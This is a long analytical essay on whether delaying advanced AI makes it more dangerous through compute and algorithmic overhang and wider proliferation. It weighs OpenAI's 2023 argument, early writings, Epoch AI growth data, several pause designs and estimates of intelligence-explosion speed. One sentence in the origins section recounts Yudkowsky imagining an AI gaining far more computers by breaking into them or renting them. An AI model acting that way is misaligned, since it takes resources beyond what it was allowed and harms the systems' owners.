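# Does delay make advanced AI more dangerous? Compute overhang and proliferation under long timelines

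## The claim that delay makes advanced AI more dangerous

In February 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described how it hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In a note, the company wrote that many of its people thought the safest course was for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. On this view, delay adds danger because chips get cheaper and methods get better in the meantime, so AI that arrives late could leap ahead suddenly, and many more groups could build it. The argument came up again in 2026, in disputes over whether to pause or slow AI development.

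It turns on two separate facts about the future. A timeline is the time until AI reaches some stated level, here roughly that of top human experts at most mental work. Takeoff is the period after that, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would last years and a fast one weeks or less. Timelines can be short or long whatever the takeoff turns out to be, which gives four combinations:

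| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Human-level AI comes soon, and people then have years to adjust as it improves. OpenAI's "safest quadrant". | Human-level AI comes soon and is far beyond human ability within weeks. |
| **Long timeline** | People have many years to prepare, and then more years to adjust. | People have many years to prepare, and then almost no time to react. |

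One of OpenAI's two reasons for its choice was that short timelines seem "more amenable to coordination". The company did not explain this, but it wrote in the same note that building AGI seemed to need huge amounts of computing power, "and thus the world will know who is working on it". Presumably, a handful of companies with enormous data centres would be easy to find and few enough to make a deal with one another. OpenAI wanted such deals. Elsewhere in the statement, it suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power used for new models grows, and it expected that slowing down together at critical junctures would be important. OpenAI hoped to reach the critical period early and then move slowly.

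The other reason was that short timelines leave "less of a compute overhang", which makes a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff gives researchers time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and everyone else time to adapt.

The bottom left corner of the table looks better than the one OpenAI picked because it allows time both before and after human-level AI. The coordination argument counts against that corner to some extent. If the overhang argument is right, the outcome it describes is less likely but just as desirable. Companies and governments have some control over when the next model is trained, but nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The dispute is therefore about whether waiting makes a fast takeoff more likely and by how much, and OpenAI gave no estimate.

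### Compute and overhang

Compute is the computing capacity (chips, data centres, electricity) that developers use to train and run AI, though the word can also mean an amount of calculation. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running is the calculation needed each time someone uses it. AI capabilities depend on both compute and algorithms, the methods that determine how much a developer gets out of a given number of chips. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes a framework in which capabilities rise continuously with both.

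An overhang is existing capacity that is not yet being used to make AI more capable. By analogy, a popular phone app released today can be on a hundred million phones within weeks, because people already own the phones. If the same app had come out when only a few thousand people had a suitable phone, it could have spread no faster than shops sold phones.

Writers on AI use the term loosely, which causes confusion. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) has the definition closest to the phone example: by the time somebody develops the software for powerful AI, enough hardware to run many copies already exists. One powerful system would then quickly become many. If the software comes while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI is expensive too and stays rare. *Computing overhang*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, instead describes a situation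 in which new algorithms can use existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did.

*Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post on the same forum, reports that the author's friends defined the phrase in different ways. The most common definition was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless, for a good reason. Arbitrarily good methods would need very little hardware, so a statement about hardware means nothing unless it specifies which methods are available. The post suggests instead that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This depends on how much compute a developer uses now and how much it could get, rather than on how many chips there are in the world.

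These definitions describe different dangers. Spare hardware for running AI allows many copies or faster ones, while spare hardware for training allows a more capable model. A compute overhang, made of chips or of money that could buy cheap chips, also differs from an algorithmic overhang, made of known or easily found methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. A policy could shrink one kind of overhang while letting the other grow.

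### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than OpenAI, and its early form had little to do with deliberate delay. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard takeoff*, wrote that hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people owned fast computers they did not know how to use for thinking. He compared a processor running at two billion cycles a second with a neuron that fires, at best, about a hundred times a second. If somebody got AI right, he expected a sudden jump as thought moved onto the faster hardware. He also imagined a slowly improving AI that got hold of far more computers by breaking into them or renting them. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as good at improving itself, but he thought that would still be a large speedup.

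Two years later, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg linked the jolt to when human-level AI arrives. Their conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), examined the popular prediction that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarized their answer, which depends on what limits AI progress.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will appear about as soon as anyone can afford the machine for it, perhaps one of the largest supercomputers of its day. Hardly any computing power will be left for extra copies, and further progress can go no faster than the supply of hardware. If ideas are the bottleneck instead, hardware will keep improving for years past the level a human-level AI needs, and whoever then has the ideas can immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. AI that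 arrives late should therefore start more abruptly than AI that arrives early. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that was both late and smooth. Salamon (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, similarly argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available by the time it is written may let AI think much faster than humans do.

Sandberg's argument only partly supports the claim about delay. He treats a late date largely as a result of the ideas being hard to find, and the same difficulty lets hardware get ahead. A government that halted large training runs for three years would delay AI for a different reason. Whether hardware got ahead in that time would depend on whether factories kept making AI chips and anyone kept buying them, and it would be possible to hold back the chips too. In 2010, Sandberg listed "perhaps even deliberate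 slowing of Moore's law", the steady improvement of computer chips, among the precautions against a late, sharp transition, though he then asked who would want such a thing. He also mentioned the opposite remedy, which was to remove the software obstacles early or speed up the copying of human brains into computers.

The idea reached a wider public through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom treated the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", his word for how strongly it resists improvement. He thought resistance might be low for hardware. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a project might grow many times over just by buying more machines, and a capable AI might also gain a great deal from quickly reading what civilisation has already written. One participant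 in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that both reserves had probably been used up already and were one-off events in any case. The second point still matters, because using up an overhang raises AI to a higher level only once, and something else, such as AI that improves AI, has to drive growth for it to stay fast afterwards.

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought existing hardware was going unused for lack of ideas. By 2023, OpenAI instead expected AGI to take huge amounts of compute. In Sandberg's terms, that makes AGI hardware-limited, so the transition to it would start gradually. OpenAI worried mostly about a future overhang, which would build up if development waited while chips improved.

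### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case against delay needs five claims.

1. Compute and algorithms go on improving during the delay. The next section takes this up, with estimates of what grows and how fast.
2. Developers can use that gain quickly once the delay ends. This depends on how long it takes to turn spare chips, money and untried methods into a better model, and the estimate of that comes second.
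3. A sudden rise in capability is more dangerous than a gradual one. The size of the difference matters most, and it enters when the added dangers are set against the time gained.
4. More actors can take part later than could take part now. This is proliferation, the spread of the ability to build or run AI of a given capability. Testing it means counting who could build dangerous AI after a delay, which follows the estimate of the jump.
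5. The added dangers outweigh what the extra time is worth. This is the last step in the weighing, and the comparison of short and long timelines depends on it.

Some of the premises can hold without the others. If data centres took so long to build that no jump could happen, the second premise would be false and the third would not apply, but cheap chips and published methods could still let many more groups develop advanced AI. A sudden jump could also happen without many more groups joining, for example if three companies owned nearly all the useful hardware.

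People who accept the third premise usually give reasons like Sandberg's. He argues that a sudden breakthrough would find most societies unprepared and leave little time to make the AIs docile, and that the first to get there would gain so much that everyone would be tempted to skimp on safety. Some of the people most worried about AI criticize the premise. Yudkowsky, who had described hardware overhang in 2008, now rejects it as a reason to hurry. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that a gradual rise can still be too quick to cope with. Their example is the step from chimpanzee to human intelligence, which was gradual but still gave other animals no time to adapt. They add that an AI which needed a large share of the world's compute might soon discover algorithms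 and chip designs that let a thousand faster AIs run. OpenAI had similarly conceded that it expected the last stages to go fairly quickly even if the transition began slowly.

Another of their objections concerns the second premise. If training an AI takes far more hardware than running it, the training hardware can run many copies as soon as training ends. Some overhang will therefore exist however early the first such AI is finished, so a critic of delay has to show that delay would make the overhang enough larger to matter.

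A slow takeoff also gives rivals time to catch up, which complicates the fourth premise. Anyone who wants short timelines and a slow takeoff has already accepted some proliferation, so proliferation counts against delay only to the extent that delay adds more of it.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who invoke overhang may be defending any of three positions. The strongest is that delay is harmful on balance. A weaker one is that delay helps, but by less than the extra years suggest. The third is that a delay can do good or harm depending on how it is designed, in particular what it stops and what it lets grow.

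A little arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Let *p* be the chance of a fast takeoff, *F* the chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and *S* the chance if it is slow. The total risk is then

*p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × *S*.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that without a delay, the chance of a fast takeoff (*p*) is 30%, and the risk is 40% if takeoff is fast (*F*) and 10% if it is slow (*S*), for a total risk of 19%. A delay gives people time to prepare, which lowers *F* to 30% and *S* to 5%. If the delay had no effect on takeoff, the total risk would drop to 12.5%. If an overhang raised the chance of a fast takeoff to 50%, the total would be 17.5%, and the delay would still help, but much less. At 60%, the total would be 20%, slightly worse than with no delay. The break-even point is 56%. Proliferation would also add to the risk, by raising *F* and *S*.

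In this example, the chance of a fast takeoff has to rise from 30% to nearly 60% before the strongest position holds. Good evidence for the first four premises lets a critic of delay defend only the middle position, because the fifth premise requires an estimate of what the preparation is worth. OpenAI's ranking of the four combinations, presented as what "many of us think", depends on such an estimate, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

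The design position requires only the weaker assumption that *p* depends on what builds up during the delay. Under that assumption, a pause that stopped training runs while chip factories worked at full speed would carry more risk than one that slowed both.

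## Identifying what grows during a delay, and estimating how much

What has built up by the time AI arrives depends on why it is late. People who warn about overhang often just say "delay" without saying what caused it, and so leave out most of what they would need to show.

### Five kinds of delay

If AI is late because nobody has had a crucial insight, the case Sandberg had in mind, data accumulate while chips get cheaper, and researchers improve methods that still fall short. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes the years before ChatGPT in roughly these terms. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Vast amounts of text already existed in digital form. The article estimates that AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, which is probably too high. The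 growth rate measured by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, implies about 170-fold. The example is also imperfect because OpenAI had had a similar language model since 2020, and part of what was missing was proof that the public wanted one.

AI may instead be late because it needs more compute than the world has, as in Sandberg's hardware-limited case. Chips and algorithms keep improving, but no overhang forms because developers use every chip as soon as they can get it.

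Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest was used for other work, such as choosing what people see on Instagram, and did little to improve the best models. A frontier developer could buy or rent some of it, so there is already an overhang without any delay. That overhang may be shrinking. In Epoch's illustration, two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80%.

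A cap on the size of training runs does not restrict chip production. Companies still buy chips to serve their existing models, and researchers still look for better methods and test them in runs below the limit. Physical compute accumulates because nobody may use it for a larger run. Most algorithmic improvements do not accumulate this way, because developers can use them in their next permitted run, so capped models keep improving. The exceptions are methods whose benefits appear only above the limit.

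A government could go further and halt both frontier training and research on algorithms while factories keep building chips. Only the stock of hardware would then grow, and developers could not use the added chips to train new models until the halt ended.

If chip production and algorithm research both stop, almost nothing accumulates, though some chips already sold would still come into service. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 chip makers had sold AI compute equivalent to 20 million of Nvidia's H100, a data centre chip from 2022. The equivalent of perhaps 16 million was running, so installing the rest would have increased the compute in use by a quarter. Research in related fields such as neuroscience would also continue and might produce something useful for AI.

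### How fast the inputs grow

Among the hardware measures, compute for the largest training runs has grown fastest, at about 5× a year since 2020 according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This growth came mostly from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5× a year. Longer training runs also contributed, accounting for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch thinks runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027, so this source of growth is running out.

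The world's total stock of AI compute has grown more slowly, by about 3.3× a year since 2022. The range in the table below comes from *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a short summary of Epoch AI's analysis. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. For example, OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

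Growth of the total has also slowed. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold in 2023 but have grown only 2.5× a year since 2024. Its *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6× over the latest year, which is probably a better guide to the next three years than the longer average. The same entry reports that the capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6×. A reserve of hardware for running many copies of a model may therefore build up faster than a reserve for training.

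Chip performance per dollar, which matters for anyone on a fixed budget, has risen by about 49% a year on average since 2023. Epoch found almost no improvement until the middle of 2024, and then a rough doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure. Researchers usually measure it by how much less training compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, estimates 2–6× a year, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also matches individual models with earlier ones that performed equally well. The results range from 2× to 400×, with a median around 10×, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×. In *Efficiency vs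 Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combines four estimates to get 2.5×, though he focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

These estimates differ partly because developers seldom disclose how much compute they used, so each comparison uses only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If algorithms improved that much every month, they would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year. Some developers also have better methods than others at any given time, and Epoch concedes that correcting for this could make growth as much as nine times slower than one of the main estimates.

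| | Growth per year | Range | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | 5× | 4–6× | 125× |
| Installed AI compute, average since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× | 36× |
| Installed AI compute, latest year | 2.6× | none given | 18× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× | 3.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 16× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 1,000× |

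The hardware rows are a fairly reliable record of the past. The two central estimates for algorithms differ by a factor of four per year, which compounds to a factor of 64 over three years.

### Whether better algorithms need more compute

All of these estimates come from a period when training runs were growing quickly. A cap would end that growth, and the algorithmic gains might slow with it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. With others from the literature included, the total reduction was still less than a factor of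 100.

They then trained models of different sizes, comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold advantage for the transformer. Another 3.7-fold gain came from a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from, and this gain also depends on scale. Measured logarithmically, the two changes made up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

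If they are right, a developer with capped compute gets less out of the methods it already has, because it can't scale them up. It also has trouble recognizing good new ones, since a method that will matter enormously in a large run may look unremarkable in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, might slow algorithmic progress substantially.

A cap meant to prevent an overhang can still leave behind an algorithmic one that nobody can measure in advance. If the transformer had been invented under a cap that allowed only small models, it would have looked like an eightfold improvement, and most of its value would have appeared after the cap was lifted.

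The size of that hidden gain depends on how much larger the runs become. In the same reconstruction, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year while training compute grows 4.1× a year. If runs became 18 times larger after a cap, about two years' growth at that pace, the advantage would nearly triple. Few methods are likely to depend on scale as strongly as the transformer did.

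A serious weakness of the experiments is that the models were small. The largest had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while leading open models now have around a trillion. Epoch points out that the result for 2023 requires extending the trend across about five orders of magnitude. It also observes that models improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily than scale would, and a developer can improve its data under a cap.

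Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, come closer to measuring what a capped developer gains. They combined the public training recipe typical of each year from 2019 to 2025 with a public collection of text from each year, and trained models on the same compute budgets. At a fixed budget, efficiency improved by only 1.57× a year, or about fourfold in three years, and data contributed more of this than model design. But their largest runs used about 50 million times less compute than the largest run known to Epoch. The experiments also excluded synthetic data (training text written by AI) and reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error training method that has driven much of the recent progress.

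For a developer held at today's frontier size, 1.57× a year is therefore probably too low. A reasonable working range is from 1.57× to Tadepalli's 2.5× a year, which gives a gain of between 4× and 16× over three years. The gain could be much larger if data and reinforcement learning keep producing improvements.

### Checking a 32,000-fold estimate

In an online debate over whether overhang is a reason not to pause AI, one commenter calculated that a three-year pause would end with a 32,000-fold jump. The commenter reasoned that Nvidia's RTX 4090 was four times as good at running models as the 3090, so three more generations would give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 times as much compute per dollar. Algorithms had historically improved faster than hardware, so they would add at least another factor of 64, bringing the total to 4,096. Developers would also be willing to double their spending on a training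 run each year, which adds a factor of 8.

The hardware factor is far too high. At Epoch's rate of 49% a year, a dollar buys 3.3 times as much performance after three years, or 4.6 times at the top of the range. Nvidia's best AI chip became about 37 times more cost-effective between 2016 and 2025, so the commenter assumed more than nine years of progress in three. Part of the mistake is treating card generations as annual. The two in the example were two years apart, and even a fourfold gain every two years would give only a factor of 8 in three years.

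The algorithmic factor of 64 amounts to 4× a year, which is well within the range of published estimates. Tadepalli's figure would give a total factor of 16, and Epoch's would give 1,000.

Doubling the spending each year is cautious by recent standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic has been increasing its spending on compute by 4× a year and OpenAI by 3×. However, the extra money might not buy a matching increase in compute, because developers would all be bidding for the same chips.

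The commenter's hardware and spending factors can't both be right. Multiplied together, they allow a training run with 512 times as much physical compute as before the pause. Three years of uninterrupted growth at 5× a year would give 125 times as much, so the pause would have to leave developers with about four times the compute they would have had without it.

With the measured hardware figure and Tadepalli's figure for algorithms, the total is 3.3 × 16 × 8, or about 420. With Epoch's figure for algorithms, it is about 26,000, close to the commenter's answer. That answer is therefore not absurd, but it depends almost entirely on the figure for algorithms, the least certain of the three factors.

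Whether to count the algorithmic factor depends on the policy. The commenter expected a pause to cap the largest training runs while other research continued. Under such a cap, developers would use better algorithms as they found them, so the jump from the last capped model to the first uncapped one would come from hardware and spending, about 26-fold, plus any hidden gain from scale. The 420 figure applies to a policy that bans training new frontier models but allows research on methods. That policy has the worst overhang of those considered here because both chips and algorithms accumulate.

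### How much chip supply depends on frontier AI

The essay that the commenter was answering objected more generally that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into better AI, leading to less investment in chip research and new factories, fewer chips, less money for data centres and fewer people entering the field. It argued that a sharp jump afterwards would be plausible if only one of these slowed down, but that if they all did, AI would not quickly catch up with where it would have been without the pause.

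Chip investment does respond to AI progress. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. By June 2026 that spending was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The companies would then have to draw on savings or raise money from investors who expect AI to keep growing. Epoch expects investors to increase spending in steps, checking the returns from each generation before paying for a larger one. A cap would block the next generation, so investors would not see the returns they were waiting for before spending more.

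The reply is that running existing models sustains demand for chips. Frontier developers had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they used part of their share to serve customers, which a cap on training would not restrict. Chips also have many buyers outside frontier AI.

The compute shortage of 2026 is useful evidence here. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, was growing by about 10× a year, while the world's capacity to supply them was growing by 3.4×. The demand figure is rough, because it relies on indirect signs such as Google's token counts and ignores the size of the models people were using. But prices also rose. Renting an AI chip for an hour cost about 30% more than at the start of the year, and rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been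 falling, climbed steeply. In November, Epoch still said demand for AI chips was outstripping supply.

This means there is no great stock of idle AI chips today, although the owner of a better algorithm could outbid other users for chips that are already running.

The shortage supports the commenter's view of what would happen during a pause. The essay had cited an earlier shortage as evidence against a jump, because it showed how many bottlenecks stand in the way of AI progress. But when customers want more chips than factories can make, losing some customers shortens the queue without reducing production. If a cap had come into force in 2026, companies serving existing models would probably have taken most of the chips that frontier training no longer needed.

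Demand would not keep growing forever if models stopped improving. Much of the new demand in 2026 came from agents, which became popular because the models behind them had improved. Without further improvements, people would keep finding uses for models for a while, but more slowly. A cap would reduce demand less than a halt to software progress, since capped models still get better.

Supply also takes years to respond. Building a very large data centre or completing a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and Epoch estimates that a new factory takes four to five. Much of the capacity that would open during a three-year pause is therefore already on order when the pause begins, although owners could cancel some of it. The essay's objection is weak for a pause of one or two years, but it becomes strong if the pause lasts ten.

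The stock of AI compute would keep growing substantially even if investment stopped rising. It grew by 2.6× over the latest year, so about three-fifths of it is less than a year old. If annual spending on chips stayed at its current level and chips kept improving by 49% a year, the stock would be about five times larger after three years. If chips also stopped improving, it would still nearly triple over that period. Both estimates ignore chips wearing out, so they are slightly too high.

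### Three years of each kind of delay

The table below collects these estimates. The higher hardware figure, 18×, assumes that the latest growth rate continues, and the lower one, 5×, assumes that spending on chips stays flat. For a missing insight, the lower figure is 3×, the gain from cheaper chips for a developer with an unchanged budget.

| Kind of delay | Growth in hardware | Growth in algorithms | Unused at the end |
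|---|---|---|---|
| Missing insight | 3–18× | Progress, but not enough | The hardware, multiplied by whatever the insight adds |
| Not enough compute in the world | 18× | 16× | Almost nothing |
| Cap on training runs | 5–18× | 4–16× | The hardware, and perhaps up to 3× more from methods that gain from scale |
| Halt to software only | 5–18× | None | The hardware |
| Halt to chips and software | About 1.25× | None | About 1.25× |

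These figures are multiples of what was available at the start of the delay, assuming a developer's share of the world's compute stays the same. A developer could get more by taking a larger share, but it could do that without a delay too.

A cap and a halt to software leave similar amounts of hardware unused for training, but AI is more advanced when a cap ends. Under the cap, better algorithms have already raised the frontier as much as a 4–16× increase in compute would. The additional jump of 5–18×, or around 50× with an unusually large hidden gain, starts from there. A halt to software leaves the frontier where it was, and the jump is probably nearer the lower end because frozen models attract fewer new customers. These estimates don't show how quickly developers could make the jump, since the chips would be busy serving customers when the restriction ended.

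For comparison, three years without a delay would raise the effective compute of the largest runs by about 2,000×, if training compute kept growing at 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency at 2.5×. Most of that increase would not be immediately available when a cap ended. The part that was available would arrive all at once, rather than over several generations of models as it would without a delay.

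The three-year figures can't simply be extended to the long timelines OpenAI was worried about. At 2.6× a year, the stock of AI compute would grow about 14,000-fold in ten years, but Epoch expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Spending can't keep growing at close to the recent rate for another decade unless AI transforms the economy. Cheaper chips are a steadier source of overhang. If performance per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, a fixed budget would buy about 54 times as much compute after ten years, even if AI spending hadn't grown.

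## Estimating how fast a backlog becomes capability

Three years under a cap on training runs would leave developers with roughly 5–18 times as much hardware as they had been using. This could cause the sudden jump OpenAI feared only if developers quickly turned the extra hardware into better AI. The pace is fairly predictable if people do the work by training larger models, but it could be much faster if AI does the research.

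### Catching up or resuming

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023) describes two simple models of what follows a pause. In the catch-up model, the underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and developers return to it once the pause ends. In the resume model, developers continue at the old rate from where they stopped, so a three-year pause sets AI back three years permanently. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was between the two but didn't know where.

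At the recent estimated growth rate of 5× a year, a backlog of 5–18× equals between one and two years of normal growth in the largest training runs. Developers who used all of it at once would recover a third to three-fifths of the growth they had lost in a three-year pause.

To tell the models apart, Stein-Perlman first asks how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, then only compute held developers back, and the catch-up model fits. It would probably have been much worse. If algorithmic progress is 2.5× a year, as Tadepalli estimates, the 2018 model would have been only about as good as a 2023 model trained with a hundredth of the compute. This favours the resume model after a halt to all software work. Under a cap, researchers keep improving their methods, so they have less progress to make up when the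 cap ends.

His other test is whether a developer could quickly carry out a run far larger than any before it without wasting most of the compute. Developers learn from each run how to do the next one. He argued that a run of 10²⁸ calculations would go better if the developer had done one a tenth of that size a year earlier, though he couldn't say how much better. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods also behave differently at larger scales, and a developer that skips the intermediate sizes learns this only during the big run.

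In ordinary development, an 18-fold backlog becomes capability over months rather than days. Suppose a developer uses it in two steps of a little over four times each, and that training, testing and learning from each model takes six months. Both steps would take a year, while normal growth of 5× a year would need nearly 22 months to produce the same increase. A developer that risked a single 18-fold step would finish in six months, about 3.6 times as fast as normal. The six months is an assumption, but frontier training runs last for months, and an 18-fold larger run on 18 times as many chips takes at least as long as the old one. The developer would also have to get the chips back from whoever was using them.

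Other evidence on whether developers would catch up is mixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as slowing in proportion to the growth of compute. On that assumption, a developer coming out of a pause lacks methods as well as chips and needs time to find the methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial counterexample. Export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet it trained its V3 model with about an eleventh of the chip hours Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale. A developer short of compute can evidently find methods that would help it even more if it had more compute.

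Stein-Perlman also thought that AI progress speeds up further progress. Better models bring in revenue and investors, attract researchers, generate data from their users and help with research. A pause interrupts these feedback loops, which makes a full catch-up less likely. Under a cap, companies can still sell their models, collect data and use AI in their own research, so a ban that also kept new models off the market would interrupt the loops far more.

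This matters only if the restriction ends abruptly or somebody evades it. It could end abruptly if the law expired, a court struck it down, or a government alarmed by a rival's progress repealed it. Raising the limit gradually would release the backlog gradually.

### How much faster an intelligence explosion would run

A backlog might become capability in weeks rather than months during a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI algorithms without needing more chips. Extra chips would still speed up progress by running more AI researchers and more of their experiments.

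Tom Davidson estimated the effect in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He was criticising Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would halt software progress in about 2030 while the world kept adding compute. Davidson calls the unused capacity that would build up "dry tinder". The plan includes safeguards against either country breaking the deal, but he doubts they would hold.

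Compute in Plan A grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases by 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster (5 × 5), and four by 2040 would make it 625 times faster (5 × 5 × 5 × 5), which he rounds to 600. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take 15 days in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

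The same rule can be written as a formula, in which *C* is the factor by which compute has grown and *a* is an exponent:

speed-up = *C*ᵃ

If tenfold compute gives fivefold speed, *a* is the base-10 logarithm of 5, or about 0.7. The results are very sensitive to *a*. If it is 0.5, 100 times the compute gives 10 times the speed, and 10,000 times the compute gives 100 times the speed. The one-year explosion would then take just over five weeks in 2033 and nearly four days in 2040. The table shows how long it would take for other values of *a*, and with the 18-fold backlog that three years of growth at the latest measured rate would leave.

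| Exponent | Speed-up from 10× compute | Duration with 18× compute | Duration with 100× | Duration with 10,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2× | 5 months | 3 months | 23 days |
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 12 weeks | 5 weeks | 3.7 days |
| 0.7 | 5× | 7 weeks | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 1 | 10× | 20 days | 3.7 days | 53 minutes |

Davidson's 100-fold figure for 2033 requires compute to grow about fivefold a year, but the world's stock grew 2.6× over the latest year. At that rate, a three-year halt would shorten a one-year explosion to seven weeks, using Davidson's exponent. If investment in chips stayed flat and the backlog were only fivefold, the explosion would take about four months. Both are large reductions, but the explosion would still take far longer than a single day.

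### Where the exponent comes from

An economic model of AI research helps to explain what the exponent measures. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the speed at which algorithms improve as

θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ.

Here *A* is the current quality of the algorithms, *K* is the compute for experiments and *L* is research labour. *F* combines compute and labour into total research effort. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, λ describes how much effort is lost when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant.

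Once AI does the research, labour depends on compute too, because the AI researchers run on chips. A hundredfold backlog therefore provides 100 times as many experiments and researchers. In this model, that makes total research effort 100 times larger and progress 100^λ times faster, so λ is the exponent in Davidson's arithmetic. λ would be 1 if research divided perfectly among parallel workers, and close to 0 if most of the work had to happen in sequence. Whitfill and Wu didn't estimate λ, and the AI Futures Project's figure is a judgement about a kind of research that has never taken place.

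A constant exponent also leaves out any minimum time that compute can't shorten. One commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gave the example of an experiment that takes a week to show results, however many chips the researchers have. Another commenter argued that today's models gain deep new skills only when a developer trains the next model, which takes far longer than generating ideas.

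Even a little unavoidable waiting makes the shortest estimates much longer. Suppose that 5% of a one-year explosion, or 18 days, consists of steps that have to happen one after another at a fixed pace. Speeding up everything else 25-fold then shortens the year to 32 days instead of 15, and speeding it up 625-fold shortens the year to 19 days instead of 14 hours. An AI might find ways around some of the waiting, but to compress a year into a day it would have to avoid nearly all of it almost immediately. The 14-hour estimate deserves little weight, and several weeks for a moderate backlog is more credible, if an explosion happens at all.

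### Whether compute would stop the explosion

Many sceptics doubt it would happen, because AI research needs experiments and experiments need compute. If compute is fixed, millions of AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips. The outcome depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, for example through better choices of what to test.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, which measures how readily one can replace the other. They used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can make up for scarce compute, and an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is plausible. If it is below 1,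 the explosion dies out unless ideas get easier to find as research advances, which Whitfill and Wu think is unlikely.

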